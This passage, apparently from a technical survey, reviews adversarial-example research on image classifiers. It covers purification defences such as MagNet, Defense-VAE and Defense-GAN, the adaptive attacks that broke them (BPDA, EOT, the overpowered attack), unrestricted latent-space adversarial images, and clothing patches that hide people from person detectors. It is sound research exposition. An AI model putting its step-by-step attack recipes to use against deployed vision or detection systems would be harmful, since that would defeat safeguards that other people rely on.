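| APE-GAN | MNIST | 100% | 2.04 | 2.17 |
| APE-GAN | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.43 | 0.72 |

The attacker aimed for a random wrong class, a harder goal than in MagNet's own tests, where any wrong answer counted. The defences forced the attacker to make changes 6% to 67% larger. But even the change of 0.72 for APE-GAN, spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, is only about 3 levels per value on the 0-to-255 scale.

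Carlini and Wagner also found that APE-GAN's outputs were about 35% further from the original images than their adversarial inputs were. The generator darkened faint lines that the attack had drawn, enlarging the perturbation it was supposed to remove.

MagNet also failed against attackers who did not know it was there. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) generated adversarial examples using the undefended classifier and measured distortion by the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. These examples easily got past MagNet on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Meng and Chen had tested MagNet against attacks based on only three other norms.

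### Filter and classifier as one network

A filter can pass a test perfectly and still offer little protection against an attacker who knows about it. Suppose a classifier computes the score 3x₁ − x₂ from two pixels, and a filter replaces both pixels with their average. An attacker who knows only the classifier and can change each pixel by 0.1 lowers x₁ and raises x₂, which would reduce the score by 0.4 without the filter. The filter cancels this change because the average stays the same. With the filter, the score becomes 3(x₁ + x₂)/2 − (x₁ + x₂)/2 = x₁ + x₂, so an attacker who knows about the filter lowers both pixels and reduces the score by 0.2. The filter therefore halves the damage, but a test using only the first attack would show no damage at all.

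Autoencoders and GAN generators are made of the same kinds of differentiable layers as classifiers. An attacker can therefore backpropagate through the filter and the classifier together, and an attack such as PGD works on the pair without modification.

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) attacked the high-level guided denoiser, an autoencoder filter that had won a 2017 competition against more than 100 black-box attacks. The filter is trained to make the classifier's scores for the cleaned image match those for the clean original. With a perturbation budget of 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, accuracy on ImageNet was 75% when the attack targeted the classifier alone, and 0% when PGD targeted the filter and classifier together.

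A defense can still be attacked when it has no usable gradient. JPEG compression has none, but Uesato and colleagues estimated one from small random changes to the image, as the model-stealing attack MAZE does. Their attack reduced accuracy with a JPEG filter from 15% to 0%. Detectors can also be evaded. One detector, a model that estimates the probability of an image, flagged 99.7% of ordinary adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, with false alarms on 1% of clean images. It caught none once the attack also searched for images to which the model assigned a high probability.

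### Defense-VAE and PuVAE

The VAE filters came after these results. Li and Ji (2018), in *Defense-VAE*, used pairs of adversarial and clean images, as APE-GAN had. The encoder receives the adversarial image x̂, and the decoder has to produce the clean image x:

loss = −E[log p(x|z)] + KL(q(z|x̂) ‖ p(z))

This is the ordinary VAE loss, except that the input and the desired output are different images. Li and Ji made 12 adversarial versions of each training image, using FGSM, a randomised FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack at four settings each. In a stronger version, they also fine-tuned the VAE and the classifier together. The table averages accuracy over the three attacks and several classifiers. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and the CelebA task was to tell men from women.

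| Dataset | No attack, no filter | Attack, no filter | Attack, Defense-VAE | Attack, fine-tuned together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.1% | 7.6% | 94.9% | 97.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.0% | 10.3% | 79.2% | 86.3% |
| CelebA | 95.2% | 5.3% | 91.6% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.6% | 5.4% | 44.3% | 50.4% |

The CIFAR-10 result is partly due to the size of the attack. The FGSM budget of 0.3 is nearly ten times the 8/255 that Mądry and colleagues used on the same dataset.

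Like APE-GAN, the filter relied on being trained on similar attacks. On Fashion-MNIST, leaving the Carlini–Wagner attack out of training cut accuracy under that attack from 83.6% to 38.3%, averaged over four classifiers retrained on the filter's outputs. Adding DeepFool, a similar attack, to the training set brought accuracy back up to 81.7%.

Defense-VAE's main advantage was speed. It took 9 seconds to clean 1,000 images, compared with 442 seconds for *Defense-GAN* (2018), which searches a GAN's latent space separately for each image.

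*PuVAE* (2019) needs no knowledge of the attack. It projects the input onto the manifold of each class, so a blurry 7 produces one version as a 0, another as a 1, and so on. It then gives the classifier the version closest to the input. The paper reports that its accuracy was competitive with the best defences of the time and that it cleaned inputs about 130 times faster than Defense-GAN.

### Were the VAE filters attacked end to end?

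Li and Ji described their main tests as white-box, but they computed the attacks on the classifier alone, without the VAE. Their CIFAR-10 results suggest that these attacks were too weak. FGSM images made with the classifier's own gradients left Defense-VAE with 43.9% accuracy on one classifier and 47.8% on another, while FGSM images made on a substitute network left only 37.2% and 32.6%. An attacker with less information should not do more damage, so the first attack can't have been close to the worst case.

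The closest thing to an end-to-end test is in *MAD-VAE* (Morlock and Wang, 2020), which rebuilt Defense-VAE for MNIST. The rebuilt version kept 97.3% accuracy when PGD attacked only the classifier. Under the "Overpowered Attack", which works on the filter's latent space, accuracy fell to 44.4% over all the attack's images, and to 33.5% when a digit counted as correct only if the classifier got it right at every setting of the attack. Morlock and Wang's own improved versions beat Defense-VAE under PGD but did worse under this attack, scoring 27.3% to 32.9% by the stricter count. They caution that the attack may be flawed, since it pulls latent codes towards other digits and the decoded images come to resemble those digits. Some of the errors may therefore be reasonable answers, so 33.5% is not a clean measure of robust accuracy.

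Nobody appears to have published an end-to-end attack on PuVAE. Its choice of the closest class is not differentiable, but the chosen reconstruction depends smoothly on the input, so an attacker could probably compute gradients through it as with any other VAE output.

A third VAE filter did face an adaptive attack, run by its own designers. The filter in *Variational Inference with Latent Space Quantization for Adversarial Resilience* (2019) rounds each latent code to one of a fixed set and limits how far the encoder can stretch distances. The attack used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which computes gradients by replacing any step that lacks a usable one with a smooth approximation. The paper reports that the attacked images received the same codes as the clean ones and that the classifier labelled them correctly. This is the best result for any of the VAE filters, but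 BPDA relies on approximate gradients, and *FlowPure* (2025) classes it as weaker than an attack that uses exact gradients.

Another response was to train the filter on attacks against the whole system. *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders* (2019) does this by applying adversarial training to the autoencoder.

Filters that need little computation still fail in the same way. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), a study of defences for the page images that AI agents work from, tested JPEG compression on 60 pages. Accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the compression and 8.3% against one who did.

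## Defense-GAN and how it was broken, 2018 to 2019

MagNet and APE-GAN failed because an attacker could backpropagate through the filter and the classifier together. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa designed a filter, Defense-GAN, that makes this much harder. It replaces the encoder with a search of a GAN's latent space for the generated image closest to the input, and passes only that image to the classifier. The first adaptive attack, in 2018, worked on fewer than half of the test images, but a 2019 attack broke the defense nearly completely.

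### Searching for the nearest generated image

The defender first trains a Wasserstein GAN on clean images. For each input x, the defence then tries to solve

minimise over z: ‖G(z) − x‖²

Defense-GAN runs the search that Creswell and Bharath had described. It takes L gradient steps from each of R random codes, then gives the classifier the closest match it finds to the input image. With 200 steps and 10 starting codes, this took about 0.68 seconds per image on a graphics card of the time.

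Samangouei and colleagues expected clean images to lie close to the generator's range and adversarial ones to lie further away, because the GAN was trained only on clean images. In theory, if the GAN has enough capacity and its training converges, the average distance from a real image to the nearest generated one shrinks to zero, so the defence should not reduce accuracy on clean images. Defense-GAN also works with any existing classifier and, unlike APE-GAN and Defense-VAE, makes no assumptions about the attack.

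Accuracy depends heavily on the number of steps. The table shows accuracy on MNIST with 10 starts, under an FGSM attack computed on a substitute network with a budget of 0.3 per pixel.

| Steps (L) | No attack | Black-box FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 100 | 97.3% | 89.5% |
| 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,600 | 99.6% | 90.8% |

With too few steps, the generated image is a poor copy of the input, and with too many it begins to reproduce the attacker's changes. The number of starts had an even larger effect, because a single search often gets stuck at a poor match. At 100 steps, accuracy under this attack rose from 53.3% with one start to 94.6% with 20.

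### Why gradient attacks were expected to fail

To attack the whole system, an attacker needs to know how the chosen code changes when a pixel changes. The search computes that code in a long chain:

z₁ = z₀ − η∇‖G(z₀) − x‖²
z₂ = z₁ − η∇‖G(z₁) − x‖²

and so on up to z_L, where η is the step size and the gradients are with respect to the code. Each code depends on x directly and also through every earlier code. The attacker therefore has to apply the chain rule through all L steps, and each step already contains a gradient of the generator. Samangouei and colleagues argued that this becomes prohibitively expensive as L grows.

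As evidence, they reported that one classifier's accuracy under white-box FGSM rose from 94.7% with 25 steps to 98.8% with 200. But shorter searches also produce worse copies of clean images, as the table above shows, so the attack may explain little of the difference.

The main tests of Defense-GAN used 200 steps and 10 random starts. In the white-box tests, the attacker knew the classifier, the GAN and the random starting codes. The table averages accuracy over four classifiers for the white-box attacks and over eight pairs of classifier and substitute for the black-box attacks. FGSM had a perturbation budget of 0.3, and the adversarial training used FGSM images rather than stronger PGD images.

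| Dataset and attack | No defence | MagNet | Adversarial training | Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, white-box FGSM | 15.2% | 13.3% | 55.7% | 97.8% |
| MNIST, white-box Carlini–Wagner | 8.3% | 3.0% | 10.0% | 96.9% |
| MNIST, black-box FGSM | 50.0% | 64.0% | 71.9% | 91.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, white-box FGSM | 10.6% | 11.7% | 60.9% | 82.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, black-box FGSM | 34.6% | 40.3% | 58.4% | 49.1% |

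Samangouei and colleagues acknowledged that a badly trained GAN lowers accuracy on both clean and adversarial images, and that it is hard to choose L and R without knowing the attack. They also found that the defence weakened quickly on Fashion-MNIST as the perturbation budget grew. Under black-box FGSM, one classifier's accuracy fell from 88.4% at a budget of 0.1 to 51.3% at 0.3, though they noted that people also struggle to recognise the clothes at 0.3.

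Defense-GAN's dependence on its GAN is a serious problem for more varied pictures. Two of the three Defense-GAN researchers later co-wrote *Invert and Defend*, which reported that the defence lowered a classifier's accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images from 95% to 44%.

### Obfuscated gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine ICLR 2018 defenses, including Defense-GAN, that were said to withstand white-box attacks but had no mathematical guarantee. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning their design denied the attacker a useful gradient. The adversarial examples still existed, but attacks that followed the gradient could not find them.

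Athalye and colleagues found three causes:

- Shattered gradients come from a step that has no derivative, such as rounding, or that gives a wrong one because of numerical errors.
- Stochastic gradients come from random choices that the defence makes for each input. A gradient computed for one choice may be wrong for the next.
- Vanishing and exploding gradients come from long chains of computation. If each of 200 steps multiplies a gradient by 0.9, the result is smaller by a factor of more than a billion. If each multiplies it by 1.1, the result is about 190 million times larger.

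Defense-GAN's search is a chain of this last kind.

They also listed signs that a defence has merely disabled the attack. One is that black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, as happened with Defense-VAE on CIFAR-10. The same sign appears in Defense-GAN's own results on Fashion-MNIST, where FGSM left 82.0% accuracy in the white-box attack, when the attacker knew everything, but only 49.1% in the black-box attack, which used a substitute network. Without a defence, the white-box attack was stronger, as expected.

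An attack with no limit on the size of its changes should succeed, because it could replace the whole picture, so its failure is another sign of broken gradients. The Carlini–Wagner attack in the Defense-GAN tests had no such limit. According to Athalye and colleagues, it fooled the most vulnerable classifier on only 30% of images and the strongest on under 5%. They concluded that differentiating through Defense-GAN's search had broken the gradients.

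### BPDA and EOT

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with steps that have no usable gradient. The attacker runs the defence exactly as it is to get the classifier's output, but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth stand-in when computing gradients. A filter g is supposed to return an image close to its input, so the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. For a classifier f, this gives

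gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, computed at the point g(x)

Suppose a filter rounds a pixel to the nearest tenth, and the classifier's score is three times the result. At a pixel value of 0.52, the filter outputs 0.5. A tiny change to the pixel doesn't alter this output, so the true gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to decide which way to change the pixel. BPDA gives a gradient of 3, so the attacker lowers the pixel to reduce the score. Once the pixel drops below 0.45, the filter outputs 0.4, and the score falls from 1.5 to 1.2.

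BPDA's gradients are approximate, so the attack often needs more steps. The stand-in should replace the filter only when computing gradients, because Athalye and colleagues found that also using it to compute the output made the attack much weaker or useless. They used BPDA to defeat PixelDefend, a purification defence built on a model that generates images pixel by pixel. Its designers had reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, and BPDA reduced this to 9%.

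Expectation over transformations (EOT) deals with randomness. If the defence applies a random transformation t to the image, the attacker targets the classifier's average output over many draws of t. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker computes the gradient for several draws and averages them:

gradient of E[f(t(x))] = E[gradient of f(t(x))]

One of the nine defences randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had thought it computationally impossible to attack a large number of these random choices at once. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to cut the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

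Researchers still use the two methods together. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tests a randomised defence by treating it as the identity function when computing gradients, and by averaging over several runs. The function substituted for the defence has to resemble it, however. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that the identity works fairly well for blurring and JPEG compression, which leave most of the picture unchanged, but much less well for diffusion purifiers, which change even clean images considerably.

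Athalye and colleagues proposed a third method, reparameterisation, for defences that run an optimisation loop. The attacker searches only among images that the loop should leave unchanged. For Defense-GAN, these are the images that the generator G can produce, so the attacker can search over codes z and compute gradients through G alone.

### What projection removes and what it keeps

Projection moves an image to the nearest point in the generator's range. Even perfect projection can't stop every attack, as an example with only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, shows. Suppose the generator can output only points on the horizontal axis, where x₂ = 0. The nearest such point to any image has the same x₁, so projection sets x₂ to zero and leaves x₁ unchanged.

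Suppose the classifier assigns an image to class B if x₁ + 3x₂ is above 2, and to class A otherwise. The clean image is (1.7, 0), which scores 1.7 and so belongs to class A.

An attacker who doesn't know about the projection mostly changes x₂, which has the larger weight. Adding (0.03, 0.10), a change with an L2 norm of about 0.10, gives (1.73, 0.10) and a score of 2.03. The classifier alone would output B. Projection removes the part of the change that points off the line, leaving (1.73, 0) with a score of 1.73, so the output is A again.

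An attacker who knows about the projection adds (0.31, 0) instead. The image is now (2.01, 0), with a score of 2.01. It lies on the line, so projection leaves it unchanged and the classifier labels it B. The defence forces the attacker to make a change about three times as large, but it doesn't prevent the attack. It could prevent it only if the class boundary did not cross the line within the attacker's reach.

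With real digits, a change along the generator's range is one the generator could produce, such as a thinner or missing stroke. *Invert and Defend* shows this on a variant of Defense-GAN that uses an encoder to choose the starting code. Attacks on the classifier alone mostly changed the background, while attacks on the whole system had to erase parts of the strokes.

### Adversarial examples inside the range

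To find out whether a real generator's range contains such images, Athalye and colleagues trained a Wasserstein GAN on MNIST and used reparameterisation to solve

minimise over z: ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is a loss that falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong answer, and c is a weight. They started from the code whose image was nearest to x and took 50,000 gradient steps, which took less than a minute per image. The attack succeeded every time.

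Distortion here is the L2 norm divided by the number of pixels, which is 784 for MNIST. Fooling the classifier alone took an average distortion of 0.0019, an L2 norm of about 1.5. Fooling it with an image from the generator's range took 0.0027, or about 2.1. Even with a perfect projection, the attack would therefore have reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%, using changes less than one and a half times as large as those needed to fool the classifier alone.

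But when they submitted these images to the real Defense-GAN, the attack failed. The search starts from random codes and stops after a fixed number of steps, so it doesn't return exactly the image it was given, even when that image lies in the range. In the two-pixel example, if the search can miss by up to 0.1, the attacker's image at 2.01 may come out at 1.95, which the classifier labels correctly. Defense-GAN's remaining protection came from errors in its search, although its designers had expected the projection to provide it.

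Athalye and colleagues then attacked the real search using BPDA, treating the search as the identity function when computing gradients. This reduced accuracy to 55% with a maximum distortion of 0.0051, equivalent to an L2 norm of 4.0. Spread evenly, that is about 0.14 per pixel, which is easily visible on a digit. They fully broke six of the seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients. Their conference slides listed the seventh, Defense-GAN, as a challenge for others because they had broken it "only partially".

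### The overpowered attack

In *The Robust Manifold Defense*, Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) began with a simplified defence that searches the generator's range for an image close to the input and rejects the input if the closest one it finds is η or more away. They then asked how badly an attacker could fool this defence, regardless of how the search behaved.

Let x be a real image and x′ the attacker's version, at most ε away from it. Suppose the defence accepts both, and the search returns the codes z for x and z′ for x′. Both generated images are then within η of their inputs. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance between two points is never more than the length of a detour, so

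‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ ‖G(z) − x‖ + ‖x − x′‖ + ‖x′ − G(z′)‖ ≤ η + ε + η

Every successful attack therefore corresponds to a pair of codes whose images are at most 2η + ε apart but get different answers from the classifier C. The overpowered attack searches for such pairs directly:

maximise over z and z′: loss(C(G(z)), C(G(z′)))
subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖² ≤ (2η + ε)²

If η is 1 and ε is 1.5, for example, the two images can be up to 3.5 apart. The attack is "overpowered" because the attacker chooses the original picture, the altered one, and the codes the search returns. If this attacker can't cause a large difference in the classifier's output, no real attacker within the budget can. This holds however badly the search works, as long as its result is within η of the input.

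The reverse doesn't follow, because a pair can satisfy the constraint even if neither image resembles a real photograph, or if the search would never return those codes. A poor generator makes this worse, because η must be larger for real images to pass, and a larger η also allows pairs that are further apart.

Jalal and colleagues ran the attack on a classifier that labels CelebA faces by gender. Of the pairs found, 93% met their distance limit, and the classifier labeled the two images differently in 57% of those. But none of the images changed the complete system's answer, because the search moved them, as in Athalye and colleagues' test. Jalal and colleagues also used such pairs to train more robust classifiers.

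### From pairs of codes to real test images

To break Defense-GAN under the usual rules, the attacker has to start from a given test image x with the correct label y. Jalal and colleagues therefore kept x fixed and searched for a single code whose image is close to it. They also had to make sure that the result would survive the errors in the defence's search, and for this they used EOT. Their attack solves

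maximise over z: E[loss(C(G(z) + σ · τ/‖τ‖), y)]
subject to ‖G(z) − x‖ / 784 ≤ 0.0051

Here τ is random Gaussian noise, which the formula rescales to an L2 norm of σ. The loss is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct one. The noise simulates the defence's errors. If the classifier misclassifies G(z) and most images a distance σ away, it will probably also misclassify the slightly different image that the search returns. In the two-pixel example, this means aiming for 2.11 instead of 2.01, so that an error of 0.1 doesn't bring the image back across the boundary.

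The attack runs as follows:

1. Find the code whose image is closest to x, and start from there.
2. Draw 100 noise patterns, add each to G(z), and compute the total loss.
3. Move z to increase the loss, minus a penalty for exceeding the distortion limit.
4. Raise the weight of the penalty if the image is over the limit, and lower it otherwise.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, restart the whole procedure several times, and keep the result with the highest average loss.

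The attack computes gradients through the classifier and the generator but not through the defence's search, so it avoids the long chain of steps that was supposed to protect Defense-GAN.

Athalye and colleagues had run Defense-GAN with far more steps than its designers did, so Jalal and colleagues tested both settings on MNIST with the same distortion limit of 0.0051.

| | Athalye and colleagues' settings | Original settings |
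|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps per start | 20,000 | 200 |
| Random starts | 20 | 10 |
| Size of the attack's noise (σ) | 0.5 | 1 to 3.5, tried in steps of 0.5 for each image |
| Accuracy under the attack | 3% | 5% |

The original settings needed more noise because a search of only 200 steps gives quite different results from one run to the next. This variation raised the defender's accuracy by only two percentage points.

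Athalye and colleagues call the limit of 0.0051 the maximum distortion of their successful attacks, whereas Jalal and colleagues call it the average and say they used it as a maximum. In either case, the later attack had no larger a budget than the one that left 55% accuracy. The later result is weak evidence about the effect of smaller changes, because its budget, an L2 norm of 4.0, is well above the average of 2.1 that was enough to fool a perfect projection.

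### Why BPDA fell short

Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020), in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, traced BPDA's weakness to its use of the identity function in place of the search. This substitution assumes that the attacked image is close to the image the search returns, which is often false when the generator's range is small.

In the two-pixel example, the classifier's gradient points in the direction (1, 3), and BPDA passes it on as if the projection weren't there. To get x₁ from 1.7 to 2.01, an attacker moving in that direction also has to raise x₂ by 0.93, which the projection then removes. The attack works, but the perturbation has an L2 norm of 0.98, compared with 0.31 for an attacker who moves along the line.

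Chen and colleagues computed a better gradient by differentiating through only a few steps of the search. After the search has found its code, their attack takes five steps uphill, away from the solution, then descends again and differentiates through that short descent. They tested this on 100 MNIST images, using a classifier that only distinguished 3s from 5s. The table gives the average L2 change needed, with pixel values from −1 to 1, so the figures are twice what they would be on the 0-to-1 scale.

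| Numbers in the latent code | BPDA | Chen and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.60 | 5.76 |
| 16 | 9.24 | 5.64 |
| 32 | 7.13 | 5.57 |

As the code gets shorter, the generator can produce fewer images. BPDA then needs much larger changes to succeed, while the overpowered attack needs only slightly larger ones. A defender testing only with BPDA would wrongly conclude that the weaker generator gives better protection. *Invert and Defend* has the same problem in its comparison. Its variant kept 87% accuracy on MNIST under BPDA, compared with 79% for Defense-GAN, but the paper did not test either defence with the overpowered attack.

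Chen and colleagues also examined the images that the search returned for their adversarial examples. Many were ambiguous shapes that didn't belong to any class. They attributed this to "holes" in latent space, codes that the generator turns into something unlike its training images. Penalising codes unlike ordinary Gaussian draws didn't remove the problem. Even so, they found that Defense-GAN protected a classifier about as well as Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. They compared their attack with BPDA and a black-box method, but not with the overpowered attack.

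## Adversarial images found in the latent space, from 2018

The attackers who broke Defense-GAN searched a generator's latent space because the defence discarded anything the generator could not produce. The same kind of search works against an ordinary classifier. Changing a latent code changes what an image shows, such as the slant of a digit or the shape of a roof, so the result can look natural even when most of its pixels are different. But a large change can also turn the picture into something else, which makes the classifier's new answer correct, so a convincing test has to check what people see in the image.

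### Searching around an image's code

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, which they presented at a conference in 2018, trained a Wasserstein GAN and then a second network, the inverter I, that maps images to codes. For pictures, the inverter minimises

E[‖G(I(x)) − x‖] + E[‖z − I(G(z))‖]

where x is a real image and z a random code. To attack a classifier f, they look for the nearest code that changes its answer:

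minimise over z: ‖z − I(x)‖ subject to f(G(z)) ≠ f(x)

The simplest version of the search draws 5,000 random codes close to I(x), generates their images and runs the classifier on them. If no prediction changes, it widens the range by 0.01 and tries again. A version that starts with a wide range and narrows it was about four times as fast. Both need only the classifier's outputs, so they work on random forests, which have no gradients.

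On MNIST, dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 made LeNet, an early convolutional network, classify it as a 3. Zhao and colleagues also attacked a classifier that distinguished churches from towers with 71.3% accuracy. The search changed the classifier's label from "church" to "tower" by sharpening roofs, narrowing buildings or changing a tree into a tower. It isn't clear that the classifier was wrong about such pictures, since a church with an added tower contains a tower.

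They proposed the distance in latent space as a measure of robustness that needs no labels. The average distance needed to fool a classifier was 1.24 for a random forest with 90.5% accuracy and 1.61 for LeNet, which had 98.7% accuracy. Across 80 classifiers, the distance rose with accuracy. The simple search needs many queries, roughly 620,000 to reach a distance of 1.24 in steps of 0.01.

In a small study with 20 digits and 13 responses to each question, people said that 88% of the images made for the random forest looked handwritten, compared with 71% of those made for LeNet. They preferred the changes to FGSM's 78% of the time. But the questions covered how natural the images looked and how similar they were to the originals, not which digit they showed. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small changes to the latent code leave the class unchanged.

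### Images made from scratch

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, generated adversarial images without starting from an original image. They define an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that looks realistic to people but that the classifier labels differently than people do. Their example is a stop sign made by an attacker, which can have a different font or size from any real sign as long as drivers recognise it.

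Without an original, the attacker needs another way to control what the picture shows. Song and colleagues used an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), whose generator receives a class label as well as a code. An extra classifier c, trained alongside the discriminator, rewards the generator for images that match the label. To make a picture of class s that the victim f labels as t, the attack starts from a random code z⁰ with m coordinates and minimises

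−log f(t | G(z, s)) + λ₁ · (1/m) Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ · log c(s | G(z, s))

The term with f pushes the victim classifier towards the wrong label. The term with λ₁ penalises any coordinate that moves more than ε from its starting value, because otherwise every search for a class might end at the same image. The term with c keeps the image recognisable as class s, at least to the auxiliary classifier. A variant also adds a small amount of optimised noise to the generated image.

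Since the classifier c can be fooled too, Song and colleagues had five online workers label every image and took the majority vote. Workers could also answer that an image showed no valid class. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority vote matched the true label 99.6% of the time.

They tested two MNIST classifiers with certificates against small perturbations, one by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang and one by Kolter and Wong. For each digit, they made 1,000 images that the classifier got wrong and measured the share to which the workers gave the intended label. They also ran PGD with a budget large enough to give a similar success rate, then showed people pairs of one artificial image and one real digit and asked them to pick the artificial one.

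| | Raghunathan and colleagues | Kolter and Wong |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible attack success with budget 0.1 | 35.0% | 5.8% |
| Unrestricted images with the intended label | 86.6% | 88.8% |
| PGD success, with its larger budget | 86.0% (budget 0.31) | 83.5% (budget 0.2) |
| People spotted the PGD image | 92.9% | 87.6% |
| People spotted the unrestricted image | 76.8% | 78.2% |

Guessing would give 50% in the last two rows, so people could usually tell that the unrestricted digits were artificial, though less often than with PGD. The success rates of 86.6% and 88.8% exclude failed searches because they cover only images that had already fooled the classifier. Success varied by digit and was only 48.3% and 57.3% for images meant to show a 1.

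### Why the certificates still hold

These results don't contradict the certificates. A certificate with a budget of 0.1 covers the images in which every pixel is within 0.1 of its value in a particular image of a digit. If someone redraws a thin white stroke one pixel to the left, a reader sees the same digit, but some pixels change from black to white. That is a change of 1, ten times the budget, so the certificate for the original image doesn't apply to the redrawn one.

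A high certified rate on test digits guarantees nothing about digits from another source. The search targets rare images that the classifier gets wrong, while a test set samples common ones. Song and colleagues say they have not broken the certified defences, because the attacker in their tests has different powers from the one those defences were built to resist. They describe the weakness as covariate shift, where the inputs in use follow a different distribution from the training data.

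Adversarial training was no more protective. Images aimed at a chosen wrong label succeeded against Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network 85.2% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the best published small-perturbation attack. The attack was weaker when transferred to other networks. Images made for that network and confirmed by the workers lowered a normally trained ResNet's accuracy from 99.3% to 92.7%, and the Kolter and Wong classifier's from 98.2% to 84.3%. Adding optimised noise lowered the accuracies further, to 73.8% and 63.0%, but the noise could reach 0.3 per pixel, three times the certified budget.

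A defender can also train the classifier on images from the attack. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) reports that this ordinary adversarial training quickly stops Song and colleagues' attack. That attack uses a fixed GAN, so once a classifier learns to label the GAN's images correctly, the attacker can find few that still fool it. The paper's own method keeps training the generator against the classifier, and its attacks continued to succeed.

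The computation needed to make such images has been an obstacle to training face recognition models on them. In *StyleAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) developed an attack in the latent space of StyleGAN, a GAN that makes detailed faces. The attack runs about 9.5 times faster than the best earlier ones. They report that training on weak versions of it also defends against stronger attacks and kinds of attack not used in training.

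### A generator of adversarial images

Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, replaced the search for each image with training. They first train a class-conditional GAN on ordinary data, then make a copy of its generator and train the copy to fool a classifier f. For a code z, a class y and a wrong label t, the copy minimises

α · cross-entropy(f(G_attack(z, y)), t) + β · ‖G_original(z, y) + ρ − G_attack(z, y)‖₂

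where ρ is a small random noise pattern. The distance term keeps each new image close to the one that the original generator makes from the same code. After training, AT-GAN made 1,000 MNIST images in 0.2 seconds, while Song and colleagues' search took at least two and a half minutes.

The table gives attack success rates on classifiers trained with PGD images. In the transfer rows, the attacker built the images on a different network.

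| Victim | PGD | Song and colleagues' attack | AT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, white-box | 5.9% | 84.6% | 91.4% |
| MNIST, transfer | 4.1% | 20.1% | 17.2% |
| CelebA, white-box | 11.4% | 89.8% | 99.6% |
| CelebA, transfer | 4.1% | 38.8% | 17.6% |

AT-GAN's white-box results look better than the earlier attack's, but the comparison of realism relies on example images, some of which are marked as unrealistic in the paper. Without human votes on what the images show, an image that no longer shows class y still counts as a successful attack.

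The paper also argues, incorrectly, that AT-GAN's images follow nearly the same distribution as real data. The MNIST classifier in the first row misclassifies 0.9% of real digits and 91.4% of AT-GAN's, which could not happen if the two sets of labelled images had nearly the same distribution. Each AT-GAN image may be close to an ordinary one, but the group as a whole is very unusual.

Zalameda, Witherow and colleagues (2026) later used AT-GAN for defense in *Attack Assessment and Augmented Identity Recognition for Human Skeleton Data*, a study first presented in 2023. They used it to make extra training data for a network that identifies people by how they walk, using skeletons extracted from laser scans. The success rate of PGD attacks fell by 8.3 percentage points for one version of the network and 6.1 for another, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered data.

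### Natural-looking patches on shirts

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes a vision system fail when a camera sees it. Early patches against person detectors worked well but were garish enough for people to notice. In *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021), Hu, Kung and colleagues searched for patches in the latent space of BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet, with the class set to "dog".

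An object detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a probability of containing something and a probability for each class. At every step, the attack generates a dog picture, pastes it onto the clothes of people in training photographs and runs the detector. It then adjusts the picture's latent code to lower the sum of a penalty for rough texture and the highest product of the "contains something" and "person" probabilities. It clips each coordinate of the code to a limit τ, since codes far from zero tend to produce unrealistic pictures. The default limit of 50 is very loose, because a standard Gaussian rarely gives values beyond 3. Ten people ranked five pictures made with different code sizes by how natural they looked, and the less natural pictures were more effective.

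The table shows average precision on the INRIA set of pedestrian photographs. A score of 100% means the detector found everyone it had found without a patch, so a lower score is better for the attacker. YOLO is a family of fast detectors, and Faster R-CNN is a slower, two-stage detector.

| Patch | YOLOv4-tiny | YOLOv4 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 64.7% | 66.5% | 61.5% |
| Dog, made for YOLOv4-tiny | 8.7% | 46.8% | 60.0% |
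| Dog, made for Faster R-CNN | 29.1% | 51.5% | 42.5% |
| Earlier garish patch, made for YOLO | 3.3% | 12.9% | 39.4% |

The dog patch made for YOLOv4-tiny was hardly better than a grey square against Faster R-CNN. The 8.7% result was also lucky, since three patches from different starting codes averaged 15.0% in *Supplemental Materials for Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021). The patches did look more natural, however. In surveys of 24 people each, between 62.5% and 75% judged each of three dog patches natural, compared with 8.3% for a garish patch and 100% for a real photograph.

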